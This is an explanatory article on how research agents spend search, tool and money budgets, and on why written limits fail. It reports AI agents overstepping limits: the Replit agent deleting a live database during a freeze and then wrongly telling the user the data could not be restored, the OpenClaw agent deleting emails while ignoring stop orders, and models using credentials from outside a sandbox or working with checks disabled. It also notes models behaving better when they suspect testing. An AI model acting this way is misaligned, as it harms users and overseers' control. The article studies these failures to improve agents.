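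Newer models have superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, so the prices per correct answer above are out of date. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a BrowseComp score of 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and newer models have come out since. A model that gets most of these questions right could also gain less from a tracker, because it has fewer failures to fix.

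Liu and colleagues ran one test with a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on 500 software-repair tasks. With a budget of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4% at almost the same cost. Giving the agent ten more calls instead of the tracker raised the share only to 53.2%. The tracker's gain was probably so large because the cap was tight. The plain agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so the harness must have cut off many runs before the repair was ready. An agent that knows it is running out of calls can submit what it has before the cutoff. With a budget of 70 calls, the tracker's gain shrank to 7 points.

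### Why agents leave large budgets unused

On BrowseComp the plain agent had the opposite problem and used only about 14 of its 100 allowed searches. It stopped with room left in its context window, either because it treated its answer as good enough or because it was stuck. Raising the cap from 30 to 100 increased the average by only half a search, since few runs had come near 30.

This also casts doubt on the accuracy gain between those two caps, from 10.5% to 12.6%. The higher cap could have changed the outcome only for the 9.2% of questions that reached the cap of 30. For accuracy to rise by 2.1 points, nearly a quarter of those would have had to change from wrong to right. That is about twice the agent's usual success rate, on questions it had not resolved in 30 searches. Some of the gain is probably chance.

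A simple remedy is to tell the agent to continue. In another experiment, whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness added a message that it still had budget and should look at other sources. Accuracy improved and then levelled off, but it levelled off at a higher point when the agent also had the tracker. At a budget of ten, agents with the tracker read almost twice as many pages as agents without it (1.09 a question against 0.60) and ran only slightly more searches. The extra reading probably helped, because search snippets often lack the detail needed to confirm an answer.

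A practical way to choose a cap is to run a sample of questions with a generous budget and see where nearly all of them finish. For an experiment with repeated runs, Liu and colleagues chose a cap of 50 searches this way, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it on only 0.8% of questions. That cap doesn't carry over to other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller model, ran about twice as many searches and reached 50 on 14% of questions. A cap chosen this way stops runaway runs but rarely affects ordinary ones, so it won't reduce the average bill much.

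### BATS: planning and checking against the budget

The second method, Budget Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS), makes fuller use of a large budget. It keeps the tracker and adds a plan and a checking step.

The agent first sorts the clues in the question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, which it uses to find candidates, and narrow ones, which it uses to test them. Starting from a narrow clue occasionally leads straight to the answer, but it can use up the budget on a detail that no search engine indexes. The agent then writes a checklist as a tree whose branches are alternative leads. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done and notes how many searches and page reads the step took. Failed steps stay on the list so the agent does not repeat them.

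When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check it against each condition in the question and label the condition as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. The next step depends on those labels and on the remaining budget:

- If the answer satisfies every condition, the agent saves it and starts a fresh attempt with whatever budget is left.
- If a few conditions remain unverified, the lead looks sound and the budget allows, the agent continues on the same path.
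- If the evidence contradicts the answer, or too little budget remains to rescue the current plan, the agent switches to another lead.

A switch or a fresh attempt starts from a short summary of what the agent found and why it failed, instead of the full history. The run ends when either budget runs out, and a model then picks the best of the saved answers.

With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page reads, BATS correctly answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, against 12.6% for the plain agent. It used 87 searches and 14 page reads on average and cost about $1.10 a question, or roughly $4.50 per correct answer. Part of the gain comes from making more calls, so a fairer comparison is with an agent that uses a similar number of calls on repeated independent attempts and takes the most common answer. BATS also beat that agent on a sample of 200 questions.

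Stopping at the first answer that passed the check lowered accuracy to 18.7%. In that shorter version, removing the checking step lowered accuracy on BrowseComp by 3.3 points, and removing the plan lowered it by 1.7. On a Chinese set of similar questions, removing the plan lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and removing the checking step lowered it by 1.4. Both parts seem to help, but it is unclear from these tests which helps more.

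### Whether more searches help

A large budget helped BATS because the method could make use of it. The results for ordinary agents are much less encouraging. Lee and colleagues built K-BrowseComp, a set of 400 questions about Korean subjects, and gave each agent ten search calls per question. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the 300 questions that people had written and checked, answering 45.67% correctly.

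Agents usually searched more in failed runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.09 searches when it was right and 9.21 when it was wrong. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 7.47 and 9.80. Eight of the ten models with usable results averaged at least one more search in failed runs than in successful ones. The clearest exception was A.X-4.0, which hardly searched at all and averaged 1.43 calls in its failed runs.

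Hard questions take more searches and agents fail them more often, so the comparison doesn't show that searching causes failure. The cap also distorts the comparison. No run could exceed ten searches, so an average of 9.80 means that at least 80% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed runs used all ten. Some of them might have succeeded with an eleventh. Lee and colleagues also caution that these counts cannot show whether ten searches were enough.

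They therefore doubled the budget to 20 searches for two models on a fixed sample of 100 questions. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, went from 29% to 28%. K-EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, went from 12% to 16%. Each point is one question, so a shift of a few points could easily be luck. The test rules out a large benefit for these two models, but not a small one. It also left out GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which might have made better use of ten more searches. Changing the search engine made a bigger difference for Gemma, whose score fell to 17% when the team replaced Perplexity's search service with Exa's. K-EXAONE gained three points from the same change.

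Extra searches may not help because, in the transcripts, many agents had already found relevant evidence and then lost track of it. One agent had to identify a K-pop group that met several conditions, including its members' nationality and whether it had released an album. The agent searched for each clue separately, applied the clues to different artists and never looked for a group that satisfied them all. It answered with a group that failed the album condition. More searches would have given it more facts to keep track of. BATS tries to catch this kind of mistake by checking an answer against each condition in turn.

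These results favour a moderate default cap, which an operator can raise for questions that need it. Anthropic similarly matches effort to difficulty in the instructions for its own research agents. A bigger budget also lets the agent open more pages, any of which might contain text planted to manipulate it.

### When a search is worth its price

A cap limits the number of searches but leaves the agent to decide which ones to make. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, study that decision in a simpler setting, where a model either searches before answering or answers from memory. They break it into three parts. Need is whether the model would answer badly on its own. Utility is how much the search improves the answer:

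*Δ*(*x*) = score with search − score without search.

A search is affordable when its expected gain, *Δ*(*x*), exceeds its price. If searches are free, the model should search whenever *Δ*(*x*) is positive. An operator with *K* searches to divide among many questions should give them to the *K* questions with the largest positive gains. Unlike a separate cap on every question, this shared budget lets searches that an easy question doesn't need go to a harder one.

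To measure *Δ*, Wu and colleagues had each model answer every question with and without a search. In one task, the model had to write a paragraph describing each of 500 people, places, products and other things whose names came from real chat logs. Another model checked what share of its claims were true. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it searched every time. When it chose for itself, it searched for 32% of the names and again scored 0.85. With ideal choices it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94, so it was searching about as often as it should have, but for the wrong names.

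The figure of 0.94 is somewhat inflated because it comes from keeping the better of the two answers after seeing both, which no agent can do in advance. GPT-5.5 also ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, so picking the better of two raises the score even if the search contributed nothing. The real room for improvement is smaller than nine points, though the study does not measure how much smaller.

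Searching can also make answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described 150 of the names accurately from memory, and searching made 48 of those descriptions worse. Searching improved 154 of the 350 descriptions that were less accurate. A search budget can therefore raise accuracy as well as save money, if it removes the right searches. However, when their budget was limited, the models in the study were poor at saving searches for the questions where searching would help most.

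Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict need from the model's internal activations, then allotted searches to the questions where it predicted need most confidently. With a budget to search for 40% of the names, this raised the scores of five open models by two to five points and left the sixth unchanged. At 20%, one model scored slightly lower than when it chose its own searches. The comparison favors the classifier, because the baseline let the model search freely until the budget ran out, so later questions could go without a search even if they needed one. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic do not have. Utility was harder to predict than need because it depends on what the search will return.

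An operator can still apply the price test to whole configurations, using a figure for what a correct answer is worth. In the BrowseComp results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the tracker to a budget of ten cost 64 cents per extra correct answer. Going from there to full BATS cost nearly $9 for each further correct answer. If a correct answer is worth $5, only the tracker is worth its cost. A law firm checking a deadline might value a correct answer enough to pay for both.

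### Settings for searches, pages and page length

Anthropic's tools closely match the formal problem because each tool has its own cap. OpenAI instead sets a single cap on the total across all tools. The table lists the settings as the two companies documented them between June and November 2026.

| Provider and setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, max_uses on web search | Searches in one turn | The model receives an error in place of results |
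| Anthropic, max_uses on web fetch | Page reads | The model receives an error in place of the page |
| Anthropic, max_content_tokens on web fetch | Length of each page, approximately | The tool cuts the text off |
| OpenAI, max_tool_calls | Calls to all built-in tools in one response | The service ignores further calls |
| OpenAI, search_context_size | Amount of search text, set to low, medium or high | No exact limit |
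| OpenAI, return_token_budget | Total text that searches return in a run | The run may stop searching |

Anthropic's page-reading tool has no default cap, so a developer who limits only searches leaves page reads unlimited. Page reads have no separate fee, which makes them easy to overlook, but the page text counts as input tokens. A developer who caps the number of page reads can also use the tool's length setting to roughly cap the tokens they add. Eight page reads at no more than 10,000 tokens each can add about 80,000 tokens, whereas eight full-length research papers would add a million. Rereading the text at later steps can multiply both totals.

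Cutting pages short can cause an agent to miss important text. For example, it may never see the exceptions for older buildings at the end of a long boiler regulation, and may report the general rule as if it had no exceptions. The filtering programs that the model writes with newer versions of Anthropic's tools also work on pages. They save tokens without always discarding the end, but the agent then depends on the filter to keep the right passages.

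When a run reaches a cap, Anthropic's service still returns an HTTP success code and puts the error inside the response, so monitoring software that checks only for failed requests will miss it. The usage figures in each response include the number of searches, which a developer can log to see how often runs reach the cap. If the model was searching from inside a program it had written, the program ends with an error when the searches run out, and presumably any remaining filtering doesn't happen.

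OpenAI's search tool can search, open a page or look for text within a page, and OpenAI charges a call fee only for searches. All three actions are recorded as web search calls, so they probably all count towards the max_tool_calls limit, though the documentation does not say so. A developer cannot use that setting to reserve ten calls for reading, because the model may use them all for searches. Even so, OpenAI's guide to its deep research models describes the setting as the main way to limit cost and delay. These models can work for tens of minutes on one request.

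OpenAI's setting for returned text accepts only two values, "default" and "unlimited", so a developer can remove the standard limit for a long research run but cannot tighten it. OpenAI also limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens, even with models that can handle more, and this limit still applies when returned text is set to "unlimited".

The documentation for these settings describes what happens once the agent reaches a limit, but mentions no running count like Budget Tracker's. Adding one is awkward when the provider runs the search tool, because the model may search several times within a single request and the developer's software can't insert a message between searches. Developers who want a tracker can run the search tool in their own harness and add the count to every result. Otherwise, they can state the cap in the instructions and rely on the model to keep count.

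## Whether agents keep to limits they are only told about

If a developer writes a cap into the instructions and nothing enforces it, the cap works only when the model stops in time. The Budget Tracker experiments could not measure how often models do this, because the harness ended every run that used up its budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) let agents run past their budgets and counted how many did.

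### Two ways to score a budget

Suppose an agent has a budget *b* and a run uses an amount *C* of the resource. Natural compliance is the share of runs that end within the budget when nothing cuts them off:

Comp(*b*) = P(*C* ≤ *b*).

Success within budget counts only the runs that also solve the task. If *R* is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, it is

*U*(*b*) = E[*R* · **1**(*C* ≤ *b*)],

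where **1**(*C* ≤ *b*) equals 1 if the run stayed within budget and 0 if it did not, and E is the average over tasks and runs.

Say an agent makes 100 runs with a budget of 20 steps each. Seventy runs end within 20 steps, and 45 of those solve the task. The other 30 go over the budget, and 15 of those solve it. Natural compliance is then 70%, and success within budget is 45%. The success rate regardless of budget is 60%.

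Compliance is a poor target by itself, because an agent that gives up immediately complies perfectly and solves nothing. Success within budget is more useful to an operator with an enforced cutoff, since the harness stops runs that exceed the budget anyway. An operator who relies on a written limit needs to know the compliance figure and how far the other runs overshoot, because a single run that makes a thousand extra searches is far worse than ten runs that each make one.

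### What untrained models did with a stated budget

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, used two versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, both small by current standards. The main test was AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which the agent carries out requests by writing Python code. Its budget covered either steps (turns by the model), calls to the apps, or tokens. In a second test, BabyAI, the agent navigated a grid described in text, with a budget on turns.

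The prompt gave the total budget, and the harness added the remaining amount after every turn. The AppWorld results for each budget come from 168 tasks that the models had not trained on, with each task run four times.

Before any budget training, the 9B model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs, at budgets from 896 to 3,904 tokens, although it could see how many tokens it had left after every turn. Tight budgets explain only part of this. The team had based the range on the token use of another copy of the model, which it had trained to solve AppWorld tasks. The largest budget was the 90th percentile of that copy's token use, so about nine in ten of its runs fitted within it, compared with fewer than half of the untrained model's runs.

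With a generous budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9B model solved the task within budget in 37% of runs and the 4B model in 19%. These figures do not separate runs that went over budget from runs in which the model could not do the task.

The copy trained to solve tasks provides better evidence about written limits. Every prompt included the same budget text that the other models received, but the copy's reward depended only on solving the task, so exceeding the budget carried no penalty. It became better at the tasks and spent more on hard ones than on easy ones, but its spending hardly changed with the stated budget, and its compliance remained weak.

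These token budgets count the text the model writes, including its reasoning, but not the text it reads. A model could therefore stay within its budget and still run up a large bill by opening long pages.

### Training a model to stop in time

The team then trained the models with rewards that depended on the budget. It compared eleven training objectives, and three of them show the main choices. One gives zero to any run that overspends, even if the run solves the task. Another gives minus one. A third subtracts a penalty that starts at zero and grows with the overspend. In symbols, the gradual version gives a run that exceeds its budget a reward of

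*R* + 1 − 2σ(2(*C*/*b* − 1)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table shows what each reward pays when the budget is ten steps.

| Run | Zero for overspending | Minus one for overspending | Gradual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task in 9 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives up after 9 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves the task in 12 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.80 |
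| Fails after 12 steps | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Solves the task in 20 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.24 |
| Fails after 20 steps | 0 | −1 | −0.76 |

An agent that is near the end of its budget and has not solved the task can give up and receive 0, or continue. Suppose continuing solves the task in time with probability *p* and otherwise overspends the budget. If overspending earns zero, the expected reward for continuing is *p*, so continuing is always at least as good as giving up. If overspending earns minus one, the expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so the agent should give up whenever *p* is below one half. Under the gradual penalty, an agent that is sure to finish at step 12 does better by overspending.

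The results fit this reasoning. The minus-one reward generally produced the highest natural compliance, but its success within budget, averaged over both model sizes and all the tests, was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. The gap was 3.3 points for the zero reward and 3.8 points for the gradual penalty, though the gradual penalty came first at a fifth of the budgets, more often than any other method. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher minus-one reward made the agent hesitant near the limit, so it sometimes gave up on tasks it could have finished.

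Enforcing the budget during training worked less well. One method cut off every training run at the limit and rewarded whatever the agent had achieved by then. Its average shortfall was 7.6 points, more than twice that of the zero-reward method. An agent trained this way never exceeds the budget in training, so it never learns to avoid doing so, and its perfect training record is no evidence that it would stop without the cutoff.

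The trained agents also kept to their limits better when given budgets that had not appeared in training, harder AppWorld tasks with new apps, or a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. But no method complied perfectly across every budget and test, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff".

The study covers one family of small models in simulated environments, and most of its comparisons rest on a single training run per method. None of the tasks involved searching the open web. Larger models generally follow instructions better, so the "fewer than half" result can't be assumed to hold for a frontier research agent. The finding about training is more likely to apply to larger models, because training also gives them little incentive to adjust their resource use to a number that never affected their reward.

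### Knowing the budget and spending it badly

An agent can keep to its budget but use it badly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for all six. In the version with tools, the budget was a number of actions. The agent could see how many it had used, and the harness blocked further actions once the budget ran out. Agents could not exceed the budget, so the test measures how well they divide it among the problems.

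In one set of six programming problems, an agent running DeepSeek-Chat had a budget of ten actions. It noted the budget at the start and chose Problem C. It spent five actions writing and rewriting a program, three repairing errors, one getting the program to compile and one testing it. The answer was wrong, and the agent had not attempted the other five problems, so it scored zero out of six.

In separate runs with one problem at a time, the same model had solved four of those five problems in two actions each, so eight actions could have earned four points. Problem C came from the easiest of the three difficulty levels, so the agent had no obvious reason to avoid it. Each repair was a sensible response to the latest error, but the agent never assessed whether another problem had become a better use of its remaining actions.

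Wang and colleagues tested six leading models against the best division of the budget that each model's own single-problem results would support. The models matched that ideal in one of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and fell short in the rest. No real agent could be expected to reach the ideal, because it depends on hindsight about which problems the model can solve, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than how often they fell short. With tools and a budget of 80% of its normal use, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3% to 11% of the achievable score. With a budget of 20%, GPT-5.5 lost 4% in programming and 63% in abstract reasoning.

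The team also tried enforcing a rule that an agent had to spend one action from its budget on every problem before spending a second on any of them. In programming with the tight budget, this raised the average scores of all three models, in one case from 2.6 to 4.1 problems out of six. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it raised two scores and lowered four.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. An agent can quickly learn from a failed test how a program is doing, but it may learn little from a short look at a mathematics problem. A first search on a country's boiler rules also tends to show quickly whether good sources exist, so it might work to have a research agent search once for every country before searching again for any of them. The study did not test this rule. An agent told only that it has ten searches may still use nine of them on the first two countries.

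### Rules that agents dropped over several days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to long, unsupervised research. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model use. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point.

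The instructions set rules on time, reviews and length. The agents acknowledged these rules early on and later ignored them:

- **Time.** The agents were to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration with three methods. It settled on the first method after five hours and dropped the other two.
- **Reviews.** Each agent had one paid credit, worth $60, for the best automated reviewing service available to it. Only one of the two used it.
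- **Length.** Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, and both abstracts were too long. A conference would have rejected the papers for length without reading them.

Breaking the length rule is the clearest failure because following it takes no judgement. The agents could write software that ran hundreds of experiments, so they could have counted pages. A check in the harness that rejected any paper over nine pages would have caught both papers.

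Both agents also left more than half of their money unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it and the agents' own reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, on the same $3,000 budget. That agent spent all of it in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

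Kirgis and colleagues link the broken rules to the long history the agents had to manage, parts of which were lost in compaction. A software fault allows a rough check of this explanation. It forced one agent to restart with a short summary 14 times and the other only five times, yet both broke the length limit. Lost context may have contributed, but the number of restarts does not explain which agents broke the limit.

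Two main runs are too few to establish a rate, and stronger models have come out since. The team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. That doubt could bias their judgement of a paper's quality but is unlikely to affect their count of its pages.

### How a written limit fails

Most of the overspending agents described earlier, such as the one in the 826-task run, had no known rule against what they did. In two other well-known cases, the user had written a rule that covered exactly what the agent then did.

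In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during what he had called a "code and action freeze". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. His screenshots also mention a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

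Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. The cause is much less certain. The agent later said it had "panicked" after a database query returned nothing, but it also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to delete the data. Masad's remedies changed that access. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat without touching the code.

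The second case has a more specific explanation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from several companies. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says the setup had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortened the agent's history and dropped her instruction. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

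Yue's screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and ordering the agent to stop twice more by 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped the agent by killing its processes.

Compaction can explain the lost instruction, but it does not obviously explain why the agent did not follow Yue's later orders, because those were new. The harness may have held her messages back until the agent finished its current round, or the model may have read them and continued. The published screenshot does not show which happened. Fortune (2026) and the other outlets all rely on Yue's account, and nobody appears to have published the full log.

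Her weeks of testing were falsely reassuring because the small inbox never filled the context window. A written limit should be tested on a job as long as the real one. A harness can also repeat the limit at every turn, as Lamb and colleagues did with the remaining budget, so that the model still sees it if a summary leaves it out. In the repeat run with GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex reread on each turn a file containing nearly all the instructions, but the draft still had badly formatted figures and no appendices. Repeating instructions therefore solves the memory problem but does not guarantee that the model follows them.

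Compaction is one of several reasons a written limit can fail. If training never penalized overspending, the model may read the limit correctly and continue as before. This is the best-supported explanation for the AppWorld results, where the harness repeated the balance at every turn, so compaction could not have removed it.

An agent can also break a limit to reach its goal. Suppose an agent is told to "find the date of the ban" and "make at most ten searches", and the tenth search fails. Most of its training has rewarded finding answers, so it may favour an eleventh search over stopping. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models. The unwanted behaviour it found, which included working with checks disabled, was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own.

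Some overruns happen because the model miscounts, especially when it has no running total. Tokens are the hardest to count. Even a tracker updates only after the model has written a turn, and models are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use. A single long turn can therefore exceed the budget before the next reminder arrives.

These causes call for different remedies, but an operator who sees only that an agent made 14 searches instead of 10 often cannot tell which cause was responsible. The log helps identify it. If the limit is missing from the last prompt before the overrun, the likely cause is compaction or faulty prompt assembly. If the limit is there but the model's notes give the wrong count, a tracker should help. If the limit and the count are both correct and the model searched anyway, adding more wording to the prompt is unlikely to fix the problem.

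### How well newer models respect boundaries

The newest figures for frontier models concern access rather than budgets. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, so that staying inside depended more on the model than on the software. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

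That is a more than twelvefold drop between two versions of the same line of models, so capable models are not bound to respect limits poorly. But 3.1% would still mean 31 violations in every 1,000 such scenarios. The scenarios are designed to tempt the model, and an ordinary research task would probably produce far fewer violations. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the true rate could be higher than the test result.

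Monitoring of real use gives a much lower number. Anthropic found the unwanted behaviour described above in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, and a long run contains many. If such incidents were spread evenly, a run with 200 completions would have up to a 2% chance of including one. They probably cluster in a few runs, which would lower the share of runs affected, but monitoring also misses some incidents. In outside testing, an Anthropic partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

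None of these figures measures how often agents keep to a search budget in ordinary use. Lamb and colleagues measured budget compliance only in small models. Anthropic's tests cover large models but a different kind of limit, and a model that is very reluctant to use someone else's password may still treat an eleventh search as harmless when its budget is ten.

Operators can measure how often their own agents keep to a written limit, at modest cost. They can write a limit of ten searches into the instructions, set the enforced cap at 40 so that overruns remain visible, and run 100 typical questions. The share of runs that end within ten searches is the rate of compliance with the written limit alone. If all 100 do, the true overrun rate is probably below 3%, the standard 95% bound for zero failures in 100 trials. The sample should include the longest jobs the agent will face, and operators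 should repeat the test when they change models.

### What a written limit adds to a cutoff

Agents do better under the same cutoff when they can see their remaining budget, as the Budget Tracker results showed. The trained agents in AppWorld also combined more app calls when the budget was tighter, making about 1.9 per step with a budget of ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The copy trained only to solve tasks made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls.

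An agent with a limit on steps learned to do more in each step, which is what such a limit encourages. If the operator pays per call, the limit therefore controls the bill less tightly than it seems to.

A written limit can also reserve part of a budget for a specific task. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent left too little money for its paper, and a lower spending cap would only have stopped it sooner. An instruction to keep $500 for writing addresses this problem, and a harness can enforce it by refusing new experiments once the balance falls to $500. A reserve matters most when the limit is on tokens or money, because an agent that reaches such a limit can't write up its findings either.

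Some limits are hard to enforce in software. A harness can count searches, but it cannot easily detect whether an agent has relied on a weak source when a better one was available, or has searched for private details about someone incidental to the question. A written rule may be the only way to set such limits, and its value depends on whether the model follows it.

Developers can train models to keep to stated limits more reliably. According to Lamb and colleagues, the makers of Kimi K3, an open model, already used a version of the minus-one reward to teach different levels of effort, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash trained with a penalty that grows from the first action. Those methods teach a model to work within limits its developer chose, but in the AppWorld experiments a single model learned to follow whatever budget the prompt gave it. People who buy access to a finished model can't train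 it this way, so they have to choose one that already complies well and add a cutoff that stops it if it exceeds the limit.

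## Deciding when an agent should stop

A cutoff ends a run at a fixed point, even if the agent is one search from the answer or did its last useful work an hour ago. Most runs should end before the cutoff, for a reason that depends on how the work is going. The table applies five stop conditions, including the cutoff, to the question about gas boilers in Europe.

| Stop condition | Test | Who applies it | Usual error |
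|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has answered the question | Every country has a date and an official source for it | The agent, or a separate checker | Too early, on the first plausible answer |
| The run reaches a cap | The agent has used its tenth search | The harness | Too early on hard questions, too late on hopeless ones |
| Recent steps found nothing new | Several searches in a row added no date, exception or source | The agent judges each result and the harness counts | Too late, if the agent decides |
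| Success has become unlikely | The agent expects to run out of budget before it finishes | The agent forecasts and the harness acts on the forecast | Too late, because agents are optimistic |
| A site or person keeps refusing an action | The same request has failed several times | The harness | Too late, if the agent looks for another way in |

A stop condition such as "an official source for each country's date" lets a second model check whether the agent has finished, which "research this thoroughly" does not. Agents tend to be lenient when they judge their own work. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that settled on the first mechanism that looked defensible and wrote its report after one shallow pass. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that asked for ideas from other fields changed where the search began, but the agent still stopped after one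 pass. Adding a loop outside the agent that could reject a stop did work. In one run, the loop rejected a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline and sent the agent back to work. In another, the extra search found nothing better than the baseline.

Refusals are easy to count, but the harness has to distinguish a ban from a temporary fault. It should count a "forbidden" error as a refusal immediately, and retry when a server is overloaded, since the server may work again a minute later. Claude Code has a rule that takes effect after three refusals.

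### When another search is worth its cost

The basic rule is to continue while the expected gain from the next search, *qV*, exceeds its cost, *c*, where *q* is the chance that the search finds the answer and *V* is what the answer is worth.

Suppose an answer is worth $1 and each search costs 10 cents, including tokens. There is an 80% chance that a usable source exists, and if it does, each search has a 30% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 24% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the source exists, so the expected gain from the next search falls.

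| Failed searches so far | Chance that a source exists | Expected gain from the next search | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24¢ | Search |
| 2 | 66% | 20¢ | Search |
| 4 | 49% | 15¢ | Search |
| 5 | 40% | 12¢ | Search |
| 6 | 32% | 9.6¢ | Stop |

In general, if the source exists with probability *p* and each search finds it with probability *h*, the chance of success after *k* failures is

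*q*(*k*) = *hp*(1 − *h*)^*k* / [*p*(1 − *h*)^*k* + 1 − *p*].

The agent has to estimate *p*, the probability that the source exists. If it estimates 95% instead of 80%, it stops after eleven failed searches instead of six, and the extra searches lose about 16 cents on average. If it is certain that the source exists, it never stops, because no number of failures can lower a probability of 100%.

Under this rule, the agent also considers only the immediate gain from its next search. Suppose a first search cannot find the answer but has a 50% chance of finding the official name of a law, and a second search using that name has a 90% chance of finding the answer. The first search has no immediate gain, so the agent skips it. Yet at 10 cents a search, running the first search, and the second if the name turns up, would gain 30 cents on average after search costs.

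*Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), a search-theory paper, shows that looking one search ahead is enough if, once the value of the next search drops below its cost, no later result can raise it above the cost again. The six-search example meets this condition. Web research often fails it, since a single page can open up a new line of enquiry. If returns merely diminish on average, the same comparison still gives the best number of searches to commit to in advance. That is a respectable argument for a fixed cap, although a rule that reacts to the results could do better.

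Stopping can also mean handing the question to a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an agent that can search or ask, where a successful search avoids both paying for a human answer and waiting for it. The best policy has two thresholds, one for how many searches can fail before the agent asks and another for when it should stop searching after asking. In the paper's worked example, an agent that has already asked keeps searching until five searches have failed. If asking costs little, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits.

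### Agents that call a result useless and search again

A stop rule based on recent results needs to specify how many unhelpful searches in a row trigger it. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that scores the usefulness of each search and, after a set number of low scores in a row, adds a "Stop searching" message to the agent's context. The method can also tell an agent to take one more step if it tries to quit while its searches are still productive. Both messages are used in training to correct clear mistakes, and the agent otherwise decides when to stop.

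Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested how well agents decide when to stop without help. They gave each agent a small search tool, eight actions, and questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They then made the tool return off-topic paragraphs. In some versions the tool recovered after one to three failures, so quitting at once was also a mistake.

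The agents recognised useless results 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Putting the five-result rule in the prompt had little effect. Two of four open models partly followed it, and the other two answered early regardless of how they judged the results. Three smaller models were shown a running count of useless results but did not use it to decide when to stop. When the prompt stated the budget, those three mostly answered on their last action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions roughly doubled their calls to the broken tool and did not improve their success.

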